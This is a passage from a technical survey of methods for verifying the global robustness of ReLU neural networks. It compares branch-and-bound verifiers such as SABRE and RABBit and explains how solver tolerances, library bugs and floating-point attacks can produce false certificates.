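If Δy₁ ≤ 0, then Δx₁ ≤ 0 and Δy₃ is at most 0.15. The two subproblems together prove the true bound of 0.2.

Splitting on â₁ would give the same upper bound on Δx₁ but, as with the single neuron in the basic encoding, leave the lower bound loose. A single sign split tightens both bounds. Both matter in a deep network because a hidden difference reaches the output along many paths, some with positive and some with negative weights.

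Fukuda and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a different tiny network, where one activation split bounds the output difference to [−0.15, 0.15] and one sign split bounds it to [−0.067, 0.15]. But global robustness limits the absolute difference, which both splits bound at 0.15.

Sign splitting keeps the triangle relaxation however many signs the solver fixes, so its bounds can stay loose. Suppose two neurons both compute p, for p between −1 and 1, and the output is x₁ − x₂, which is always 0. Let p be 0 in the first copy and 0.1 in the second. The relaxed program allows x₁ = 0 and x̂₁ = 0.1 at one neuron, and x₂ = x̂₂ = 0.1 at the other. The bound on the output difference is still δ = 0.1 after the solver has fixed both signs. Splitting on the activation states gives the correct bound, 0.

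Fukuda and colleagues accept that SABRE is incomplete, but argue that it seldom runs out of useful splits because a reasonably hard problem has more signs to split than the solver has time for. Time limits also make the completeness of activation splitting largely theoretical. On the problems it solved, SABRE examined between 24 and 116 subproblems on average, depending on the benchmark, whereas 406 unstable ReLUs allow up to 2⁴⁰⁶ combinations of states. A solver that switched from sign splits to activation splits would be complete, but Fukuda and colleagues leave when to switch to future work.

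### SABRE on 817 problems

SABRE starts from RaVeN, a verifier that does not branch. Banerjee, Xu and Singh introduced RaVeN's method of tracking the differences between runs through the layers in *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. If the bounds do not settle a problem, SABRE runs the network on the pair of inputs that the linear program returned. It stops if the pair violates the property. Otherwise, it splits on the sign of one neuron's Δy and puts both halves in a queue.

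SABRE chooses which neuron to split using the *dual* of the linear program, a second program whose solutions give bounds on the output difference. The dual's objective has a separate term for each neuron, so SABRE can quickly estimate how much each split would tighten the bound.

For comparison, Fukuda and colleagues built two versions that split on activation states. One scores the neurons in each run separately, and the other also accounts for the differences. The table gives the number of problems each method solved. The last two columns count only problems that RaVeN had not solved, and the last column gives results for the two versions in the order above.

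| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | RaVeN | Sign splitting adds | Activation splitting adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12, 9 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23, 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6, 8 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28, 31 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24, 23 |

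SABRE solved 319 of the 817 problems (39 per cent), including those solved by RaVeN, while the activation-splitting versions solved 208 and 213. The choice of neuron also mattered. When SABRE picked neurons at random, it added only 8 problems on CIFAR-10 and 9 on traffic signs, fewer than activation splitting added with well-chosen neurons.

These image problems are global only in a narrow sense, because both inputs come from a small box around one seed image. Each pixel can differ from the seed by at most 2/256 to 12/256, depending on the problem, so even the widest box covers less than a tenth of each pixel's range. A certificate therefore applies only to pairs of images close to the seed, while the windowed algorithm and VHAGaR cover every array of pixels in the domain. The ACAS Xu problems use the wider operating ranges of the original benchmark, with δ = 0.1.

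The small boxes also make the results hard to extrapolate. They leave far fewer neurons unstable than the whole domain would. But δ is between an eighth and a quarter of the box's width, compared with 1/127 of the pixel range in the MNIST tests of Wang and colleagues, and difference constraints improve most on separate triangles when δ is a small fraction of the domain's width.

### Why activation splitting won on CIFAR-10

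The CIFAR-10 result depends on δ. At δ = 1/256, sign splitting solved 5 problems beyond those RaVeN solved, and the two activation-splitting versions solved 16 each. At 2/256, sign splitting solved 10 additional problems, and the activation-splitting versions solved 8 and 11. At 3/256, sign splitting solved 8, and the activation-splitting versions solved 4 each.

Fukuda and colleagues explain that a small δ gives narrow difference bounds, so a sign split has little error to remove. This is consistent with the geometry, because a narrower range of Δy shrinks the trapezoid but not the two copies' triangles. Fukuda and colleagues add that the CIFAR-10 network has many more unstable neurons than the other convolutional networks, so each sign split brings only a small local improvement.

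However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of δ. As δ increased, the boxes around the seed grew from between 2/256 and 4/256 to between 6/256 and 12/256, and the time limit rose from half an hour to two hours. The unstable-neuron explanation also fits poorly with the MNIST measurements. As the average number of unstable ReLUs rose from 17 to 406, the number of problems solved fell from 39 and 40 to 15 and 17 for the activation-splitting versions, but only from 41 to 24 for sign splitting.

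Fukuda and colleagues also searched for the largest δ that each method could certify. On many ACAS Xu and fully connected MNIST problems, only SABRE certified any δ above zero. On traffic signs, SABRE certified a larger δ than the simpler activation-splitting version on five problems and a smaller one on five others.

### Branching over many runs

RABBit, an earlier branch-and-bound verifier for several runs, splits on activation states. In *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, Suresh, Banerjee and Singh apply it to *universal perturbations*, in which an attacker adds the same change e to many images. No pixel of e may exceed δ. RABBit computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy on 50 given images under the worst such e.

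The proof has to use the fact that the runs share e. Suppose e is a single number between −1 and 1, and the correct class leads by at least 0.5 + e on one image and by at least 0.5 − e on another. Either lead can be negative for some e, but their average is at least 0.5, so no single e changes the class of both images. RABBit searches for such weighted averages while it splits neurons.

RABBit can branch on the runs jointly or separately. Joint branching keeps the shared perturbation e in every subproblem, but the number of cases multiplies across runs, so 10,000 subproblems for two runs cover only 100 cases per run. With the same number of subproblems, separate branching covers 5,000 cases per run, but it only improves the constant terms of linear bounds whose coefficients RABBit fixed beforehand. A small mixed-integer program then combines the results of both.

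Suresh and colleagues limited verification to 50 minutes for each set of 50 images. Their largest reported gain was on a CIFAR-10 network, where RABBit, a sound but incomplete verifier, proved an average worst-case accuracy of 59.8 per cent, compared with 55.0 per cent for the best earlier verifier.

Branching on each run separately would do little for global robustness over a wide domain. Take the neuron from the basic encoding with y between −1.5 and 1.5 and |Δy| ≤ 0.15. The best linear bounds with a common slope are

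0.5y ≤ x ≤ 0.5y + 0.75,

and they allow a difference of 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.75 = 0.825, the same as the basic encoding's relaxation. Further branching on either run cannot tighten these bounds, because the true ReLU touches both lines. Universal perturbations avoid this problem because each run stays close to a known image, so y has a narrow range.

### What single-network methods could add

Verifiers that analyze a single run of a network have improved in several ways that could also help verify pairs of runs. The four papers below formulate their techniques for a single network and do not test them on two copies.

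The windowed algorithm of Wang and colleagues solves many small programs, each with a few binary variables. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* uses the same approach for one network but is better at choosing which ReLUs to encode exactly with binary variables. Its verifier solves the relaxed program once and uses the solution to estimate how much encoding a given ReLU exactly would improve the result. It needs about a sixth as many binary variables as an earlier selection rule for the same accuracy. Combined with a short run of α,β-CROWN, it left 8 to 15 per cent of images undecided on networks where α,β-CROWN alone left 20 to 58 per cent.

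The idea would correct a weakness in the windowed algorithm, which scores the first two neurons of the small network equally although only the first causes the error. At the relaxed optimum, p rises by 0.1 and q falls by 0.1, so Δy₁ = 0.05 and Δy₂ = −0.15. The relaxed solution has Δx₁ = 0.1, which is 0.05 more than any real pair allows, and Δx₂ = −0.15, which is possible. A score based on the error at this solution would select the first neuron. The paper lists global robustness among the hard problems for current verifiers, but its formulation is for local robustness.

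Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, show that an exact program does not need a binary variable for every unstable ReLU. If a program maximises a sum in which a neuron's output x has a negative weight, the maximisation makes x as small as possible. The constraints x ≥ 0 and x ≥ y, where y is the neuron's input, then force x = max(y, 0) without a binary variable. Only neurons with positive weights need one, which is about half of the last hidden layer. Xu and colleagues prove that earlier layers allow no such reduction unless P = NP. To use fewer binary variables throughout the network, their verifier computes bounds layer by layer and treats each layer in turn as the last. It reduced verification time by up to 58 per cent compared with MIPVerify, the tool of Tjeng and colleagues.

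For a pair of runs, the saving does not depend on the signs of the weights, because a neuron's weight in the output difference w(x̂ − x) is w in the second copy and −w in the first. If no ReLU follows the output, the program therefore needs exactly one of a and â for each neuron in the last hidden layer. The windowed algorithm could use this whenever it bounds a Δy. With 30 exact neurons in each of two layers, this would reduce the binary variables from about 120 to about 90. VHAGaR could not use it in the same way, because its constraints compare class scores, and a neuron can have a positive weight in one comparison and a negative weight in another.

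Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, derive constraints from subproblems that the verifier has already finished. For example, if the verifier proves that no violation exists with neurons 1 and 3 both off, the constraint a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1 holds for the rest of the search. They strengthen these constraints by dropping neurons that the proof did not need. Their method works on networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which are too large for earlier methods that rely on a general solver to produce the constraints.

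The method applies directly to the binary variables of two copies. If a search proves that no violation has a neuron on in the first copy and off in the second, the new constraint is a ≤ â, where a and â are the neuron's binary variables in the first and second copies. This constraint has the same form as one of VHAGaR's dependency constraints, but it holds only for violations, while VHAGaR's holds for every permitted pair. SABRE's finished subproblems would not give such constraints unless the program also had a binary variable for the sign of each Δy.

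*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) adds linear constraints that each involve several neurons, but only for a few selected neurons, because computing them for all neurons takes a lot of computation. With these constraints, the verifier Marabou solved 49 per cent more local robustness queries on fully connected MNIST networks and took 17 per cent less time. The two sloping lines are already constraints of this type, since each links a neuron to its counterpart in the other copy. Constraints on several such pairs together could also capture the inputs that the neurons share.

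Several runs provide some evidence about training for stable neurons. Suresh and colleagues tested RABBit on CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different training. For an ordinary network, RABBit proved a worst-case accuracy of 65.4 per cent against universal perturbations of up to 1/255. For two networks trained to be certifiable, it proved 84.0 and 83.6 per cent against perturbations of up to 2/255. The tests left out images that a network misclassifies without any perturbation, so these figures do not show whether training for certifiability reduced ordinary accuracy.

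Training can make neurons stable near real images, but making every neuron stable over the whole domain would make the network linear. A neuron that is stable everywhere computes either a linear function of its inputs or zero, so a network that needs its nonlinearity must have neurons that switch between the two somewhere in the domain. For global robustness, narrower difference bounds are a better training target than stability. GROCET trains for them directly, with some loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

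### The methods side by side

The times in the table below can't be used to rank the methods because they were measured on different hardware. Wang and colleagues used a four-core computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, while Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen ran VHAGaR on a server with two processors, 2 terabytes of memory and eight graphics processors. The methods also solve different problems, with different values of δ. QEBVerif and LUCID, for example, compare two different networks on the same input. For the windowed algorithm and GROCET, the table gives the largest network with a usable bound.

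| Method | Guarantee | Domain | Largest network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex on two copies | Exact | Whole domain | 16 hidden neurons | 8 h |
| Basic twin program | Exact | Whole domain | 32 hidden neurons | 74 s; over 24 h for 64 neurons |
| VHAGaR | Exact if it finishes, otherwise a sound interval | Whole domain | 2,077 neurons | 5 min per pair of classes at δ = 0.05 |
| Windowed algorithm | Sound upper bound | Whole domain | 5,824 hidden neurons | 3.5 h |
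| GROCET | Sound upper bound | Whole domain | 5,824 hidden neurons | 2.8 h |
| RaVeN | Sound, incomplete | Small box around a seed image | 9,518 neurons | About 1 min |
| SABRE | Sound, incomplete | Small box around a seed image | 9,518 neurons | About 7 min when it succeeds, with a limit of 10 min |
| RABBit | Sound lower bound on accuracy | One shared perturbation of 50 given images | ConvBig, a convolutional CIFAR-10 classifier | Limit of 50 min |
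| QEBVerif | Exact if it finishes | Small neighbourhood of one input | Two hidden layers of 512 neurons | Limit of 1 h |
| LUCID | Sound upper bound | Whole domain | 200 hidden neurons, among fully connected networks | 10 min to 12 h, across all networks |

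## When a solver's answer is a proof

Suppose a solver finishes a twin program and reports a largest output difference of 0.05. An engineer who writes "certified ε = 0.05" on this basis is making a claim about the network in the car, and the claim follows from the solver's number only if five things are true:

- The program describes the network that actually runs, including the scaling of its inputs.
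- The bounds L and U on every neuron, and l and u on every difference, hold for all permitted pairs.
- So do all the other constraints that speed up the search.
- The number is the solver's proven upper bound, not the value of its best solution.
- The solver's arithmetic is accurate enough.

Allowing runs that the network never performs can make ε too large but not too small. If the program excludes real runs, or the solver discards the branch that contains the worst pair, ε can be too small, and the output won't show the error.

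### Bounds that exclude real runs

Bugs in bound calculations have already produced false certificates. The library auto_LiRPA computes neuron bounds for several verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition. In *FocusBranch*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) used the library to check whether changing a few pixels of an image can change its class. It reported "Verified" for some images even though other methods, including a mixed-integer program, had found such changes. Deng and colleagues traced the error to the code for few-pixel changes. The underlying method is sound, but the code assumes that every input lies between 0 and 1, whatever range the user specifies, and their networks can take rescaled inputs outside that range.

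A mixed-integer program for the small three-ReLU network would contain such a mistake if it assumed inputs from 0 to 1, when they actually run from −1 to 1. The bounds on y₁ = p + 0.5q would then be 0 and 1.5, so the encoding would treat the first neuron as always on and drop its binary variable. For p = q = −1, it would require x₁ = −1.5, although the real neuron outputs 0.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, found an earlier bug in the same library, auto_LiRPA. They trained 26 small networks to resist attack around chosen inputs, except at 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks do not find. Any verifier that certifies an input with a nearby planted counterexample is wrong. On one network with average pooling, a layer that replaces blocks of values by their means, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT certified all nine such inputs when they split on activation states. Both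 tools used auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the blocks lie exactly side by side and gave no warning when they did not. Its developers have fixed the bug. A 2023 version of Marabou wrongly certified 29 of 30 inputs on three other networks, for unknown reasons.

Sixteen of the networks were plain fully connected or convolutional ReLU networks, the kind that twin encodings usually handle. They contained 137 of the counterexamples, and no tool made a false claim about them. This is only mildly reassuring, because the tools mostly gave no answer on these inputs within the 100-second limit.

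A user can look for such errors with little computation by running the network on many sampled pairs and checking that every y and Δy lies within its bounds. Dependency constraints need the same test, since a wrong tie rule or a forgotten clipping step also excludes real pairs. A single violation proves there is a bug, but the constraints may be invalid even if every sample passes. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifier ACT compares sampled runs with its bounds in this way. ACT still had ten wrong or unsupported answers in the 2026 competition.

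### What a time limit leaves

A solver that stops early certifies only its proven upper bound. For example, if the best input pair it has found gives an output difference of 0.04 and its upper bound is 0.07, it has certified the property for ε = 0.07 but not decided it for ε = 0.05.

By default, Gurobi calls a solution optimal when it is within a relative distance of 10⁻⁴ of the proven bound, according to a reply in the forum thread *The output of Gurobi's solution isn't qualified as its own input*. For ε = 0.05 this tolerance is 0.000005, so a certificate should quote the bound and not the best solution. The same applies to classifiers. VHAGaR adds the smallest representable step to the largest failing threshold, but near 10 in double precision that step is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, far smaller than the solver's own tolerances. A cautious user would add a larger margin.

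### An "off" neuron that outputs 0.01

Solvers accept small constraint violations because their arithmetic has rounding errors. By default, Gurobi treats a binary variable as 0 or 1 if it is within 10⁻⁵ of that value, and an inequality as satisfied if it is violated by at most 10⁻⁶ (*Tolerances and User-Scaling*).

The first of these tolerances matters when the big-M constants are large. Take a neuron with L = −1,000 and U = 1,000, whose encoding includes

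x ≤ 1,000·a and x ≤ y + 1,000(1 − a).

With a = 0.00001, the solver treats the neuron as off, yet the first inequality allows x = 0.01. The second inequality also allows this value for any y above −999.98, so a neuron with y = −500 can output 0.01 instead of 0. With a = 0.99999, the solver treats the neuron as on, and it can output y + 0.01.

If ε is about 0.05, one such neuron with weight 1 on the output can account for a fifth of it, and five can account for all of it. Constants of this size are plausible over a whole domain. On one CIFAR-10 network, the best bound the windowed algorithm could find, even for the output difference, was 1,287.

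This error is in the safe direction, because the tolerance only adds solutions. At worst the solver reports an ε that is too large or a violating pair that does not exist. Either can still prevent certification, and in the car example the safety proof would have failed if the bound had been more than 18 per cent higher. Gurobi does not specifically search for solutions that depend on the tolerance, so the extra 0.01 may or may not appear in the result.

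Tighter neuron bounds are the best remedy. With U = 10, the off neuron can output at most 0.0001. A user can also tighten the tolerance, but the minimum for Gurobi's *IntFeasTol* is 10⁻⁹, not zero. Gurobi warns that tightening it often slows the solver and has limited success, and recommends a separate setting, IntegralityFocus.

Too tight a tolerance can even lead to a false proof. AIMMS's *GUROBI MIP Integrality*, a documentation page for software that calls Gurobi, warns that the solver may then falsely conclude that a problem has no solution. When the program searches for a pair that violates the property, that conclusion serves as the proof that the property holds.

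### Why pairs of runs are more exposed

Solver tolerances are absolute, so they matter more when a query about two runs measures a small difference between numbers that may be large. If a class score is about 100, an error of 0.01 changes it by one part in ten thousand, which hardly matters to a question about the score itself. If the scores of the two copies differ by 0.05, the same error is a fifth of that difference.

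Rounding in the deployed network has a similar effect. Single-precision numbers near 100 are about 0.000008 apart, which is about one part in 13 million of their value but one part in 6,500 of a difference of 0.05.

The tolerance can also cause a larger error with two copies of the network than with one. The big-M error can only raise a neuron's output, so in a single copy it can increase the network's output only at neurons with positive weights. With two copies, it can widen the difference between their outputs by raising neurons with positive weights in the second copy and neurons with negative weights in the first. If the positive and negative weights have the same total size, the possible error doubles.

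The difference constraints reduce this problem because their two sloping lines contain no binary variables. If Δy is bounded between −0.01 and 0.01, these lines limit Δx to at most 0.005 when Δy = 0, which excludes the false value of 0.01. No constraint in the basic encoding excludes it.

### Two attacks on a complete verifier

MIPVerify, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, is complete for a network that computes with exact real numbers. Real computers round, and different programs round differently. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this mismatch to find misclassified images that MIPVerify had ruled out. For each image they did the following:

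1. They darkened the image until MIPVerify only just certified it.
2. They used the verifier to find a permitted perturbation that brings the winning class's lead almost to zero.
3. They made random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the pixels, staying within the permitted limits, until the running network chose another class.

They tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of convolutional layers, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the successes.

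These failures occurred only where the lead was nearly zero, and the third step overcame leads of at most 0.00032. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its looser bounds left a margin.

A bound on output differences can include a margin for the running network's numerical error. If the exact outputs differ by at most ε, and the running network's output is always within η of the exact value, then two computed outputs differ by at most ε + 2η. For a network with ordinary weights, η is probably small compared with 0.05, but the guarantee requires a proven value for it. Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger δ and claiming a smaller one gives no guarantee.

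An attacker who chooses the weights can make the rounding error arbitrarily large. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network in which one neuron adds a huge number ω, −ω and 1. The exact sum is 1. In double precision, ω + 1 rounds to ω when ω is 2⁵⁴ or more, so a computer that adds the 1 before subtracting ω gets 0. When the network runs, it adds the 1 last and gives some inputs a different class from the rest. MIPVerify found only one class in the whole domain, with three solvers and all 8,500 settings Zombori and colleagues tried. A twin program with the same rounding error would find equal outputs in both copies and certify any ε.

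Zombori and colleagues also spread ω over 20 or 50 layers, which leaves typical weights of about 6 or 2. At the smallest ω the attack still fooled all three solvers in more than 92 per cent of cases, and at larger values it always did. They used it to hide a backdoor that an attacker can trigger in a digit classifier by brightening one corner pixel. Slightly perturbing the weights defeats this particular attack. It is mainly a concern for authorities that certify other people's networks, since engineers who train their own have little reason to fear it.

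### Checking a violating pair

Checking a violation of global robustness requires no neuron bounds or solver. The checker confirms that both inputs are in X and at most δ apart, runs the network on each, and compares the outputs. The solver's inputs may break these limits by up to its tolerance, so the checker should first move them back within the limits. In the forum thread about Gurobi, the solver reported its own solution as infeasible when a user fed it back as input.

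The check should not allow any tolerance on the inputs. In the small network, outputs differ by at most 0.2 when δ = 0.1. A checker that accepts inputs 0.1001 apart would accept a pair whose outputs differ by 0.2002 and wrongly conclude that ε = 0.2 fails. Ladner and colleagues changed the competition rules in 2026 for this reason. Inputs must now meet the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the outputs with one fixed version of the software. A tool whose counterexample misses the required output violation by at most 10⁻⁴ still earns its points, but that counterexample does not count against another tool that claimed a proof.

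A false certificate is hard to catch because the organisers usually notice it only when another tool finds a counterexample. In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances and had one wrong or unsupported result, while NeuralSAT solved 2,637 and had 94. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a test set from the SoundnessBench project in which every instance has a counterexample, so any claimed proof there points to a bug.

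### Proofs that a small program can check

A solver can also supply evidence that no violating pair exists. For a linear program, this evidence is a *Farkas certificate*, a list of non-negative multipliers, one for each inequality. The multiplied inequalities add up to a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1, so no point satisfies them all.

Multipliers can prove bounds in the same way. For the first neuron of the small network at δ = 0.1, the upper sloping line gives Δx − 0.5Δy ≤ 0.075, and the range of Δy gives Δy ≤ 0.15. Adding the first inequality to half of the second gives Δx ≤ 0.15. A checker can check this sum in exact fractions without knowing how the solver found the multipliers. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists the conditions to check: no multiplier is negative, the left sides add up to the claimed expression, and the right sides add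 up to no more than the claimed bound.

A branch-and-bound search proves its result with a *proof tree*, which records every split and has a certificate for each final subproblem (*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, 2025). A tighter relaxation therefore shortens the proof as well as the search. For the sum of 20 neurons, plain branch and bound needs at least 131,072 certificates on the basic encoding, while the interleaved encoding needs a single certificate with 40 multipliers.

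The interleaved proof must also justify the two sloping lines. It can do this by splitting on both activation states, because the lines follow from linear inequalities for each activation pair. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes such exact certificates for neuron bounds and added constraints too, so that nobody has to trust the solver.

The proof checker must also be reliable. Marabou produces proofs, but its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first proven-correct checker for neural network proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, so most published certificates still depend on trusting the verifier's code.

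An exact-arithmetic solver would remove the solver's rounding errors, but Jia and Rinard expect it to be too slow. The neuron bounds would also need exact arithmetic, and the result would still apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic. They suggest quantisation to make the mixed-integer program and the running network agree. If all activations are multiples of one step and all weights are multiples of another, every exact product is a multiple of the two steps' product. If the machine's error is less than half of the steps' product, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error.

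### Which inputs the certificate covers

The domain X of an image network is usually a box that also contains noise, so Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen describe their property as an over-approximation of the meaningful images. The certificate holds for real photographs, but its ε may be larger than any realistic pair would produce.

The difference can be large. Suppose the small network receives only inputs with p ≤ 0. Whenever y₁ is positive, y₃ = 1.5p − 0.5q is negative, so the output is always 0. The smallest valid ε for these inputs is therefore 0, while the certificate for the whole box gives 0.2. Adding p ≤ 0 to both copies would let the solver find the smaller value. The same fix isn't available for photographs of roads or handwritten digits, because no comparable formula describes them.

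Per-pixel limits, like those in the car example, can shrink the box, but an engineer who uses them has to either show that the camera cannot exceed them or make the system reject images that do.
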